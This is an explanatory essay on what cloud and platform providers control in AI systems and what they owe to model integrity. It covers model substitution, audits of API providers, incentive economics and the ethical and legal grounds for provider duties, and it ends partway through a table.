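# What cloud and platform providers owe to the integrity of AI systems

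## What do cloud and platform providers control in an AI system?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of processing power, or compute, and so does running it for millions of users. That compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which few organisations can afford to build.

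Most AI companies therefore rent hardware from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the largest of which are called hyperscalers. Other companies run models on their customers' behalf, or host model files for download. All of these companies are providers, meaning that they supply the infrastructure or platform on which other people train, store or run AI. A company that makes a model is its developer. Even the best-known developers depend on providers. The research group Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

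People usually tie responsibility to control, so whether providers owe anyone more than the service they sell depends a good deal on what they can do to the models they host.

### From chip to user

A hypothetical small company sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patients' notes. The company downloaded a model with published weights from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share and download models. It then trained the model further on rented machines, where the model now handles most of the hospitals' requests. The company sends difficult cases to a larger commercial model through a managed model service, a platform that runs a model for customers and returns answers to their requests.

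The data centre is the lowest layer of the system. Its operator controls the chips, power supply, cooling and network, and can see how much electricity the machines draw and how much data flows in and out. The operator can also replace parts, update the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and cut the power to everything at once. It learns almost nothing about hospitals or patients this way, but a bad change to the firmware can undermine all the software that relies on it.

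The next layer is infrastructure as a service, in which a cloud company, which often also operates the building, rents out computing capacity and the customer installs its own software. The provider knows who is paying, which chips they use and how hard those chips are working. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and to estimate how many calculations a job used. To establish what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would have to look directly at the customer's code and data.

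On ordinary rented machines, a provider could often inspect a customer's work, because it administers the layer beneath the customer's software. Unless the customer uses hardware designed to keep the provider out, the limits are mostly contract, custom and the provider's own rules on staff access. Cutting off a customer is easier than inspecting its work. Providers already close accounts routinely, and Heim and colleagues rated this kind of enforcement "highly feasible". Stopping one model while leaving the customer's other work alone is much harder, because the provider generally does not know which job is running which model.

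A managed model service has far more control. The platform runs the weights and processes each request, so it can record what the hospital sent and what the model returned. Whether it keeps these records, and for how long, depends on the contract and the settings. The platform can also move customers to a new version of the model, run the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or change the filters that screen requests and responses. It can refuse to serve a particular customer or withdraw a model from everyone.

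The company with this control is often not the model's developer. The hyperscaler clouds all offer models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic alongside models with published weights, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that hosting since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. So the note-summarising company may send its difficult cases to a model whose developer neither runs it nor earns a share of what the company pays.

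A model hub has a different sort of power, mostly over files that haven't been downloaded yet. It can inspect the files, see which account uploaded them and count downloads. It can also alter a file, correct or falsify the label showing who published it, and delete the page. It has no control over copies that people have already downloaded, so if it removes the hospital company's original model, the copy on the rented machines will keep working.

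The doctors interact only with the application. The company that makes it chooses the models, writes their standing instructions, sets its own filters, sees what the doctors type, and can withdraw the product. But it cannot easily check the layers underneath. When the managed service returns an answer, the evidence of which model produced it is typically a name in the response and a line on the bill.

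### What integrity means

An AI system has integrity when its model, safeguards and records are what their suppliers claim, and nobody has altered them without authorization. Testing for this involves four questions, and the hospital assistant could fail any of them.

- Are the weights unaltered? An intruder gets into the company's storage and replaces the model with a version that leaves out allergies whenever the notes mention a certain drug.
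- Is the promised model the one that answers? The managed service charges for the large model, but at busy hours it passes requests to a cheaper one.
- Are the safeguards still in place? An engineer turns off a filter against dangerous dosage advice to cure a slowdown, and forgets to turn it back on.
- Are the logs true? After a patient comes to harm, the records show the filter working on every request that night, although it was off.

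A system can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. For example, the weights may be unchanged while the filter is missing and the log is false. Integrity is also separate from quality, so a model that writes poor summaries is intact if it is exactly the model the hospital was promised. Theft is a separate but closely related problem, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged but can run the copy or remove its safeguards.

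Ordinary security measures such as locks and firewalls may keep out an intruder who wants to replace a model's weights, but they don't stop the provider itself from substituting a cheaper model.

### Who secures what

Cloud contracts divide security work under the shared responsibility model. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the usual division, in which the provider handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware and the software that splits it among customers, while the customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning its own data, user accounts, settings and applications. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that an organisation running its own machines does all the security work, and hands some of it to the provider on moving to the cloud. The organisation keeps a lot of that work if it rents raw infrastructure,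 and much less if it uses finished software.

When customers run AI on raw infrastructure, their security responsibilities include the model. Microsoft tells customers who build their own models on Azure that they manage the security of those models, along with their data and applications. *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a staff blog from Oracle A-Team, adds that the customer has to secure the weights and make sure nobody tampers with them during deployment, and that the cloud company is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model the customer chose to run.

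This division of responsibility is defensible because the customer controls its passwords and its choice of model, and because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a provider's protections can fail if the AI company is careless. But it leaves some of the work to nobody, or to somebody who cannot do it.

Under the usual division of responsibility, the hospital company answers for the model from the hub, but a small company has little hope of finding a planted behaviour among billions of numbers. Buyers further down the supply chain are no better placed. According to Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026), businesses buy AI products without any standard way to assess the security of the underlying model.

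In a managed service, the provider runs the model and keeps the records, so most of the security work is rightly the provider's. The usual division of responsibility covers securing the platform, but it makes no one responsible for proving to the customer that the named model answered or that the log is complete. It also leaves out the patient, who has no contract with any of these companies.

When something goes wrong, the parties tend to blame one another. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, describes the developer blaming the configuration, the cloud company blaming its customer, and the application team blaming the limits of the model. The coalition's response is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its board approved in May. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping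 for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, lists the framework's five layers as business and usage, information, application, platform, and "model provider", which here means the developer. The governing rule is that exactly one party is accountable for each activity, so "shared" does not count as a final answer.

That would be better than a circle of blame, but it doesn't settle how an outsider would check the accountable party's work. A voluntary framework also binds only companies that have accepted it, for instance in a contract.

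### Three kinds of duty

The word "duty" covers several different things in this area, and arguments about providers go wrong when people slide between them.

A commercial duty is one the provider owes under a contract. For example, a cloud company might promise to keep its machines available 99.9% of the time and to refund part of the bill if it doesn't. The customer can bargain for more, or accept less for a lower price.

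A safety duty is a duty to prevent harm to customers or the public through security, screening, reporting or refusal of service. Providers already have some of these duties. For example, Heim and colleagues cite laws that require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. A customer cannot release a provider from that duty because it protects other people.

A structural duty concerns how a provider or its market is organised. For example, a rule might require a cloud company with its own AI models to offer rival developers the same chips on the same terms as its in-house team. A provider could break such a rule without a security failure or injury to anyone, so people who accept safety duties may still reject structural ones.

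The same act can be both a commercial duty and a safety duty. For example, a provider has a commercial duty to guard a developer's model weights if the developer paid for that protection. It may also have a safety duty to guard them if a thief could use the model to hurt people. In that case, the security may be inadequate even if the developer is satisfied with it.

### Four roles for compute providers

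The most developed proposal for safety duties at the infrastructure level comes from Heim and colleagues, who gave compute providers four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects models, data and machines from theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information about its customers and their use of compute.
- As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their activities match what they have reported.
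- As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws compute when customers break the rules.

Airlines already do something like all four. Regulations require them to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. The paper also gives a practical reason for choosing cloud companies. There are few of them, and each typically serves several AI firms. A regulator could use the size of customers' usage to identify the few developers working on the most capable models, and would not have to involve the rest.

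The scheme only partly addresses integrity. Record keeping, verification and enforcement are mainly ways for a provider to watch its customers, and a provider could do all three faultlessly while quietly swapping one model for another. The authors also excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they allowed that the same capacities might help there. The exclusion matters because providers have the most control over what the user gets when they run a managed service. Providers could not fully perform even the securer's role in 2024. The authors thought the usual protections, with adequate effort by customers, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not persistent experts with ample resources.

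### Who owns the compute, and where it is

There are few providers, and the case for working through them depends on this. Synergy Research Group estimated that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before (reported in Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
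| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The top three cloud providers now hold 61% of the market, down from the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%.

These shares cover all cloud infrastructure spending, much of it unrelated to AI. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Not all of that compute is for rent, since Meta has no cloud division and Google uses much of its own. The estimate also misses some owners, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

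The leading developers have even fewer providers to choose from. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. SpaceX trains models too, and Epoch AI notes that it now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

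Most of the machines are located in a few countries, as well as being owned by a few companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Most other countries have little, and many have none that the public can rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 and found AI-capable chips for rent in only 30 countries. Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available in eight American locations and one in the Netherlands. The paper calls countries with hardware fit for training the "Compute North", countries whose hardware suits running finished models the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert".

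The count is old for this field. It covered only which chips each location offered, not how many, and excluded Google's own AI chips. In another count from the Oxford Internet Institute, which Deloitte quotes, 34 countries host public AI compute and 24 have access to the kind needed for training.

A data centre's location affects who can enforce its provider's duties. A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own territory. It can also write rules for machines abroad, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that such rules are difficult to enforce and that other states may contest them. A hospital in a country with no AI data centres may therefore depend on a foreign government to enforce any duties its provider has beyond the contract.

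## Where does profit pull against integrity?

A provider would often lose money by letting a customer's AI system go wrong, so a customer such as a hospital has less need of a government inspector. Customers who catch the provider altering a model can leave, and a break-in at one customer frightens the others. But this only gives the provider an incentive to prevent failures that customers suffer, notice and can act on. It can still profit from failures that hurt somebody else or that nobody sees.

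### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights from a cloud company's machines and uses the model to break into a bank's computer systems and steal money. The developer may sue the cloud company or move to a rival. The bank has no contract with the cloud company and may never learn where the model came from. If the cloud company sets its security budget by its own likely losses, it will count the possible loss of the developer's business but not the money stolen from the bank.

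Safety spending can fall short even when all the harm lands on businesses inside the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a chain with one upstream company, which develops a language model, and two or more downstream firms that sell competing products built on it. Travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot are the paper's example. The companies make their choices in this order:

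1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and prices follow from demand.

Everyone maximises profit. Accidents cost the downstream firms money through fines or lost reputation, and the developer pays for none of them directly. A firm's cost per unit of output is

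$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the developer's safety data and $k$ is the firm's own. The cost would fall to $a$ with perfect training, $b$ is the penalty for imperfect training, and $\beta$ sets how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

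The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, since a safer model saves customer firms money and the developer can charge them more for it. But the developer spends the money first and then bargains with each firm separately, and it captures only part of what each firm gains. The firms would collectively pay for more safety training, but they can't do so when each bargains alone.

The shortfall can be large. Under a flat subscription fee, if the downstream firms still do some safety training themselves, the developer invests $\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$ times the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit, where $\phi$ is the developer's bargaining power. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both one half (invented values), the developer invests about a quarter of that level. The downstream firms, by contrast, generally invest more than the industry's combined profit would justify, because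 each wants an advantage over its rivals.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the finished products raises safety if it is above what firms already do, and the developer doesn't cut its own investment in response. When the minimum applies to the developer's model instead, firms do less training themselves. A modest minimum therefore shifts training to the developer without making the products safer, although it can save money because one developer's training serves every firm. Only a minimum high enough to replace all the firms' own training raises the total amount of training. Very strict rules of either kind can drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use the model.

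Liability rules can also fail to increase investment in safety. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fee to match and nobody's safety investment changes. Adding new liability does raise investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the added liability mainly reduces everyone's profits and may also reduce investment.

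These results apply only partly to cloud companies, which don't train the AI model, but the argument about shared benefits does carry over. A cloud company that strengthens the barriers between its customers pays once and protects them all, but it recovers the cost from customers who bargain individually or pay a list price. Competition between cloud companies might not fix this. When Tsoy extends the economic model to several upstream companies with switching costs, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change their investment in safety.

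In two respects, a cloud company has less reason to invest than Tsoy's developer. The firms in the model know how much the developer has invested before they agree on a fee, and they can add training if they want more. The hospital company cannot see whether its provider has neglected the firmware, so it won't pay extra for good firmware, and it cannot repair bad firmware. But a cloud company suffers directly when its own security fails, while the developer in Tsoy's main model loses nothing from accidents.

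The model is also of little use to the bank. It excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. An outsider's loss affects the companies' choices only if one of them loses money because of it, through a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

### Charging for one model and running another

A managed service saves money if it secretly substitutes a smaller model or runs the right one at lower precision (quantization). Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a provider might also switch models for operational reasons, such as heavy load on the one the customer requested. A provider can also keep the model but reduce how much reasoning it does. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) sets out to audit this practice.

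Cheating of this kind pays when the saving is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught:

$$S > p \times L$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A service answers a billion requests a year using a model that costs one cent per request to run. If it secretly sends a tenth of them to a smaller model that costs 0.4 cents per request, it saves $600,000 a year. Exposure would cost it $6 million in refunds and lost business, so cheating pays if the chance of detection is below 10%.

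The chance of detection depends on how good the tests are and whether anybody runs them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for models with published weights. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests, then runs the advertised model on a separate machine to calculate how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. Honest services use different settings, which can make the whole batch look more or less likely, so the test corrects for this before counting the answers that still look very unlikely. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

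The researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the advertised model. In one of the harder cases, the previous release of the same model answered a tenth of the requests. An audit of 200 requests caught the substitution 33% of the time, and an audit of 400 caught it 62%.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that somebody audits the invented service. If the audit uses 200 requests, the overall chance of detection is 6.6% and the expected loss is $396,000, so cheating is still profitable. With 400 requests, the chance rises to 12.4% and the expected loss to $744,000, which makes cheating unprofitable. The extra requests cost only a few cents, but they change the provider's best choice only if someone sends them and customers believe the result. The provider can also reduce its risk of detection by cheating less. When the old release answered only 5% of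 requests, the 200-request audit caught it 9% of the time.

Across all the substitutes and settings, *API-TAIL* usually did much better than this. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but in one case it detected none, even with 400 requests. It also treats several levels of numerical precision as honest, so it isn't designed to detect quantization used to save money.

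Quantization is especially hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A statistical test did better on large models, but it also did no better than chance when the quantized version supplied only a fifth of the answers. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model. Cai and colleagues saw more promise in attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running.

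*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can also wrongly flag honest providers for substitution when those providers add standing instructions to a model. Its own test examines the model's choice of software tools, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models evaluated. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest controls. Outsiders can now detect a crude substitution fairly reliably, at least when the provider isn't trying to evade the particular test.

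The bill is harder to check than the model. Services usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and some of the tokens they bill for may never appear in the answer. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider could overcharge under each of three systems for auditing token counts. All three relied on evidence the provider supplied.

### What audits of real services have found

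*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular provider) at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Every endpoint offered a version of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the genuine model for comparison. They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from each endpoint.

The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. It adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result should be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

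Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both precisions the researchers accepted as standard. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock failed several, while Microsoft's Azure and Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed all of theirs. One of Perplexity's versions differed from the genuine Llama about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers. The test cannot show why an endpoint differs, so the causes of the eleven failures could include quantization, added watermarks and mistakes.

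Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can see those mistakes unusually well because it publishes its weights and then sees other companies run them badly. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each vendor in November 2025 and compared the results with those from its own service. It looked at tool calls, the structured messages a model writes to make other software do something, such as search a database. The table gives the share of tool calls in the correct format for two Kimi models.

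| Who ran the model | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| Google Vertex | 85.8% | not listed |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| vLLM (free software) | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| SGLang (free software) | 95.5% | 73.1% |

The lower scores can come from software faults rather than cheating. The last two rows are free programs for running models, with no vendor behind them to cheat, and some well-known companies scored about the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 0905 from its official published files and got only 218 valid tool calls, when more than 1,200 were possible. The software was leaving out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply, garbling empty messages, and rejecting tool calls whose labels were slightly off. After fixes, the number rose to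 1,007, which gives the 76% in the table. Most of the remaining errors arose because vLLM had no equivalent of a component in Moonshot's own service that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered.

Vendors could therefore have produced these scores without secretly substituting another model, though the scores don't rule that out. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls differences between vendors "widespread" and traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong settings. Moonshot also sells access to its model, Kimi, so it gains when rival vendors look bad, which makes its emphasis on innocent causes more believable.

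The strongest evidence of deliberate substitution comes from a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Their fingerprinting method asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. It was right 96% of the time on endpoints they had set up themselves.

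Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights that costs far less to run. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for that, although a fingerprint doesn't prove intent, as Zhang and colleagues note.

The profit motive does not explain some of the other failures well. One reseller's "GPT-5-mini" matched the larger and more expensive GPT-5, which suggests a testing error or careless routing. The worst fall in quality was in Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Its fingerprint matched the right model every time, so something else was wrong, perhaps the settings.

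*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) covers ten gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. Its classifier recognised GPT-4.1 in 90% of baseline answers. The figure was between 76% and 92% for eight gateways, but 42% and 38% for the other two. The gateway at 42% looked normal on the other models, while the one at 38% scored poorly on every model listed for it. Such a large, persistent gap is more suspicious than a single bad result, and most of the gateways did not show one.

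The audits suggest that outright swaps are mainly a problem among obscure resellers, and that established providers more often make mistakes or undisclosed changes. This roughly fits the detection condition. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Such sellers have little to lose from exposure, while Amazon or Google would lose far more than it could save by swapping a few models.

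Profit can also contribute to mistakes. Finding the errors in vLLM took skilled work. A vendor that skips such work saves money, as does one that swaps in a cheaper model, and the hospital gets a worse summary in both cases. If customers choose by price and speed because they can't see accuracy, a careful vendor has higher costs and no more sales.

### Customers a careful provider would question

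Some customers are profitable and probably dangerous. A provider that asks them what they are doing may lose the sale, and it will get no credit from the people it protects because they won't know about it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an account earns a cloud company $500,000 a year in profit and carries a 1% chance of enabling a crime that costs other people $100 million. The expected harm is $1 million, twice the profit. If the company expects to bear a tenth of any harm, its expected loss is only $100,000, so it makes more money by keeping the account and not investigating it. Competition makes this worse, because a customer who is turned away can try another provider. If that provider accepts, the first has given up the revenue without preventing the crime.

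The resellers are an example of the conflict. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official terms of service forbid reselling access, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict sales in certain countries. But when a reseller passes requests to the genuine model through a paid account, the official platform earns money on each request. If the platform searched hard for resellers, it would be searching for some of its own heavy users. It still has a reason to search, because resellers who sell fake versions of its models damage its reputation.

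### Clouds that invest in their customers

The conflict is sharper when the customer is a developer that the cloud company partly owns. The US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend a large portion of the money invested on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to computing power and talent, and give the investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

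The deals have since grown. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity.

The Commission's staff were concerned with competition, but the same ties affect integrity. A cloud company might find evidence that a developer has switched off its safeguards or falsified its records. Reporting any customer puts that customer's payments at risk. If the cloud company also owns a hypothetical $50 billion stake in the developer, and the news cuts the developer's value by 2%, it loses another $1 billion. A provider with such a stake is a poor choice to monitor the developer, even if it has good technical access.

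The developer also has a conflict of interest. It knows its model best and could check whether the cloud provider is serving it properly, but if it has promised to spend billions with that provider, it can't easily threaten to leave. Revenue arrangements may further weaken its incentive to check. OpenAI no longer receives a share of what Microsoft earns from hosting its models, so when Microsoft serves a customer a degraded version, OpenAI loses some reputation but no hosting revenue.

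A large stake in a developer gives a cloud company an extra reason to guard the developer's model weights, because a theft would reduce the value of its investment. These ties therefore probably strengthen protection against thieves while weakening the provider's willingness to police the developer. A cloud company that also trains competing models must protect a rival's secrets from its own staff.

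### When integrity pays

None of this makes dishonesty the industry norm. Twenty of the 31 endpoints in Gao and colleagues' audit showed no detectable difference from Meta's weights, and Fireworks matched Moonshot's perfect format score on both Kimi models. *API-TAIL* also tested 26 endpoints from independent providers that it presumed honest, and flagged none of them in more than 7% of trial audits. That rate would probably have been higher if the providers had frequently swapped in the kinds of model that its method detects well.

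Providers also have commercial reasons to protect integrity, and reputation is one. Moonshot AI plans to keep a public leaderboard of vendors because it expects the exposure to make them take more care, and a vendor near the bottom has reason to fix its software. Large customers, such as a bank that spends $50 million a year, can run their own tests and negotiate the right to inspect, with contractual penalties if the provider falls short. For a hyperscaler, the strongest reason may be fear of a breach, because many customers share its machines and a flaw in the barriers between customers could make them all lose trust in it at once.

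Each of these depends on customers being able to leave. In *Platform power in AI*, Luitse (2024) traced how AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud developed from 2017 to 2021, using their product pages, blogs and press releases. The companies combined their chips, development tools and ready-made AI services into integrated systems, which Luitse argues creates dependence and lock-in. A customer that has built its product with one cloud's tools may tolerate a lot before rebuilding it on another.

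Small customers benefit from the demands of large ones only when both get the same protection. If a bank insists on secure firmware, a hospital using the same type of machine gets it too. But a managed service handles each request separately, so it can send the bank's requests to the full model and the hospital's to a cheaper one, even if both paid for the full model. The hospital is less likely to notice the switch than the bank would be.

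## Do providers owe the public more than their contracts require?

A provider has very little financial reason to look after a hospital's patients. If it owes those patients anything, the reason must be something other than money or a contract. There are four plausible reasons: the provider contributes to the harm, it could prevent the harm with little effort, the public depends on its service, or it has accepted the job.

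These are easier to judge on a single case. Suppose the company that sells the hospital assistant keeps its model's weights in rented storage. One night somebody signs in with an employee's password, from a network that the cloud company's security team links to earlier break-ins, and overwrites the weights. This could be an intruder planting a dangerous change, or an employee working late from a hotel. The cloud company has grounds for suspicion but no proof. Its contract makes the customer responsible for its own passwords and model, and has no clause about warnings. The cloud company can do nothing, warn the customer, open the customer's files to investigate, or shut down the machines.

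### Four grounds for a duty

The argument from contribution has three premises:

1. Nobody may knowingly help to cause serious harm to other people without a very good reason.
2. A company that runs a tampered model supplies the means by which the model harms patients.
3. The cloud company has reason to believe that it is running one.

So the cloud company must stop helping, or at least act to make the harm less likely. The first premise is hard to reject, because most people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to rescue. The second is more doubtful, because the electricity company also supplies the means and nobody blames it for bad medical summaries. But the electricity company doesn't know what happened that night, while the cloud company has the log. Since the cloud company only has a suspicion, a warning is probably enough at first. The argument gives a provider much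 less reason to look for tampering, and a provider that never looks will rarely have the knowledge that the third premise requires.

The argument from capacity doesn't depend on who contributed. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything comparably important, we ought to do it. That principle applies to many people, so we need a way to choose among them. One way is to use the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. That party would bear the loss, which gives it a reason to compare them correctly. LawAI's *Mapping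 AI Policy* (2026) includes the idea among the factors that should shape AI regulation.

The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost can change during a single incident. Before the break-in, it was the customer, which could have required a second sign-in step for almost nothing. Afterwards it is the cloud company, because it already has the suspicious record and the customer may not have looked at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of tampering and that a tampered model would do $1 million of harm before anyone noticed. The expected harm is $200,000. A warning costs $200 of staff time and, if customers act on half of such warnings, prevents $100,000 of expected harm. Shutting down the machines would prevent the other $100,000, but it isn't worthwhile if the disruption costs the hospitals $300,000. The chance of tampering would have to exceed about 60% before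 a shutdown was better than a warning.

Calabresi's test is a rule for deciding who should bear a loss. Turning its result into a moral duty requires Singer's principle or something like it, and people who think we owe strangers very little will reject that step.

The argument from public dependence has two premises. The first is that a business that the public depends on and can't easily replace has to take the public's interests into account, and the second is that large cloud companies are now such businesses. The first premise is older than computing. English common law obliged innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers on reasonable terms, because a traveller at night had nowhere else to go. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses. The second premise is more plausible for the three companies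 with 61% of the market than for a small rental firm.

In the test case, dependence is mostly a reason against a shutdown, since hospitals that rely on the assistant would lose it without notice. It is also some reason to give a warning. But the traditional duties of innkeepers and carriers concerned access, price and reasonable care of guests and goods, and extending them to watching over a customer's model requires a further argument.

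The last ground for a duty is that the provider volunteered. If a cloud company advertises round-the-clock threat detection and a customer therefore doesn't buy its own, the company has led the customer to rely on it and shouldn't ignore what its detectors find. Professions such as engineering similarly attach duties to membership. Of all the arguments, this is the easiest for a provider to accept, but a provider can also escape it most easily, by promising less. It is also weaker for patients than for customers, because patients probably never saw the advertisement.

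All four arguments support a warning, though the argument from dependence supports it only weakly. They lead to different conclusions about a shutdown, and none clearly requires the cloud company to open the customer's files.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The main international standard for company conduct uses a version of the contribution argument. The Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They aren't a treaty and create no legal liability, but the responsibility they describe applies "over and above compliance with national laws". Principle 13 distinguishes three kinds of involvement:

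- A company causes harm through its own activities, which include omissions.
- A company contributes when its activities combine with someone else's to produce the harm, or when it helps or encourages someone else to do it.
- A company is directly linked when the harm is connected to its products or services through a business relationship, such as a customer, although the company didn't contribute.

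A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help to put it right. A company that is only linked to the harm should try to get the party causing it to prevent it. How much it can do depends on its leverage, meaning its ability to change that party's wrongful conduct. Under this scheme, leverage affects what a company should do once it is involved, but the power to prevent harm does not by itself make the company responsible, as it would under the capacity argument.

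In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied the same categories to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It classes compute and cloud providers, along with investors and chip makers, as "suppliers of AI inputs". The OECD expects these suppliers to investigate and address harms connected with their services, although most of its examples are for a second group, the companies that build, deploy or operate AI systems. A company can belong to both groups. A hyperscaler that rents out raw machines and also runs a managed model service probably does, because the service involves operating models for customers.

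Two of the OECD's worked scenarios of involvement are useful comparisons for cloud companies, although none of the scenarios is about one. In the first, a company sells worker-monitoring software to a buyer with a record of unlawful union busting, who uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked adequate safeguards, and the buyer's record was a warning. In the second, a university obtains the same software for a study and secretly monitors its own staff. The seller did not contribute to that harm because it had no reason to expect this use.

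In the other scenario, a company buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. The buyer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, that link "may evolve into a contribution".

Applied to the hospital assistant, the categories might come out like this:

| What the cloud company does | Likely involvement | What it should do |
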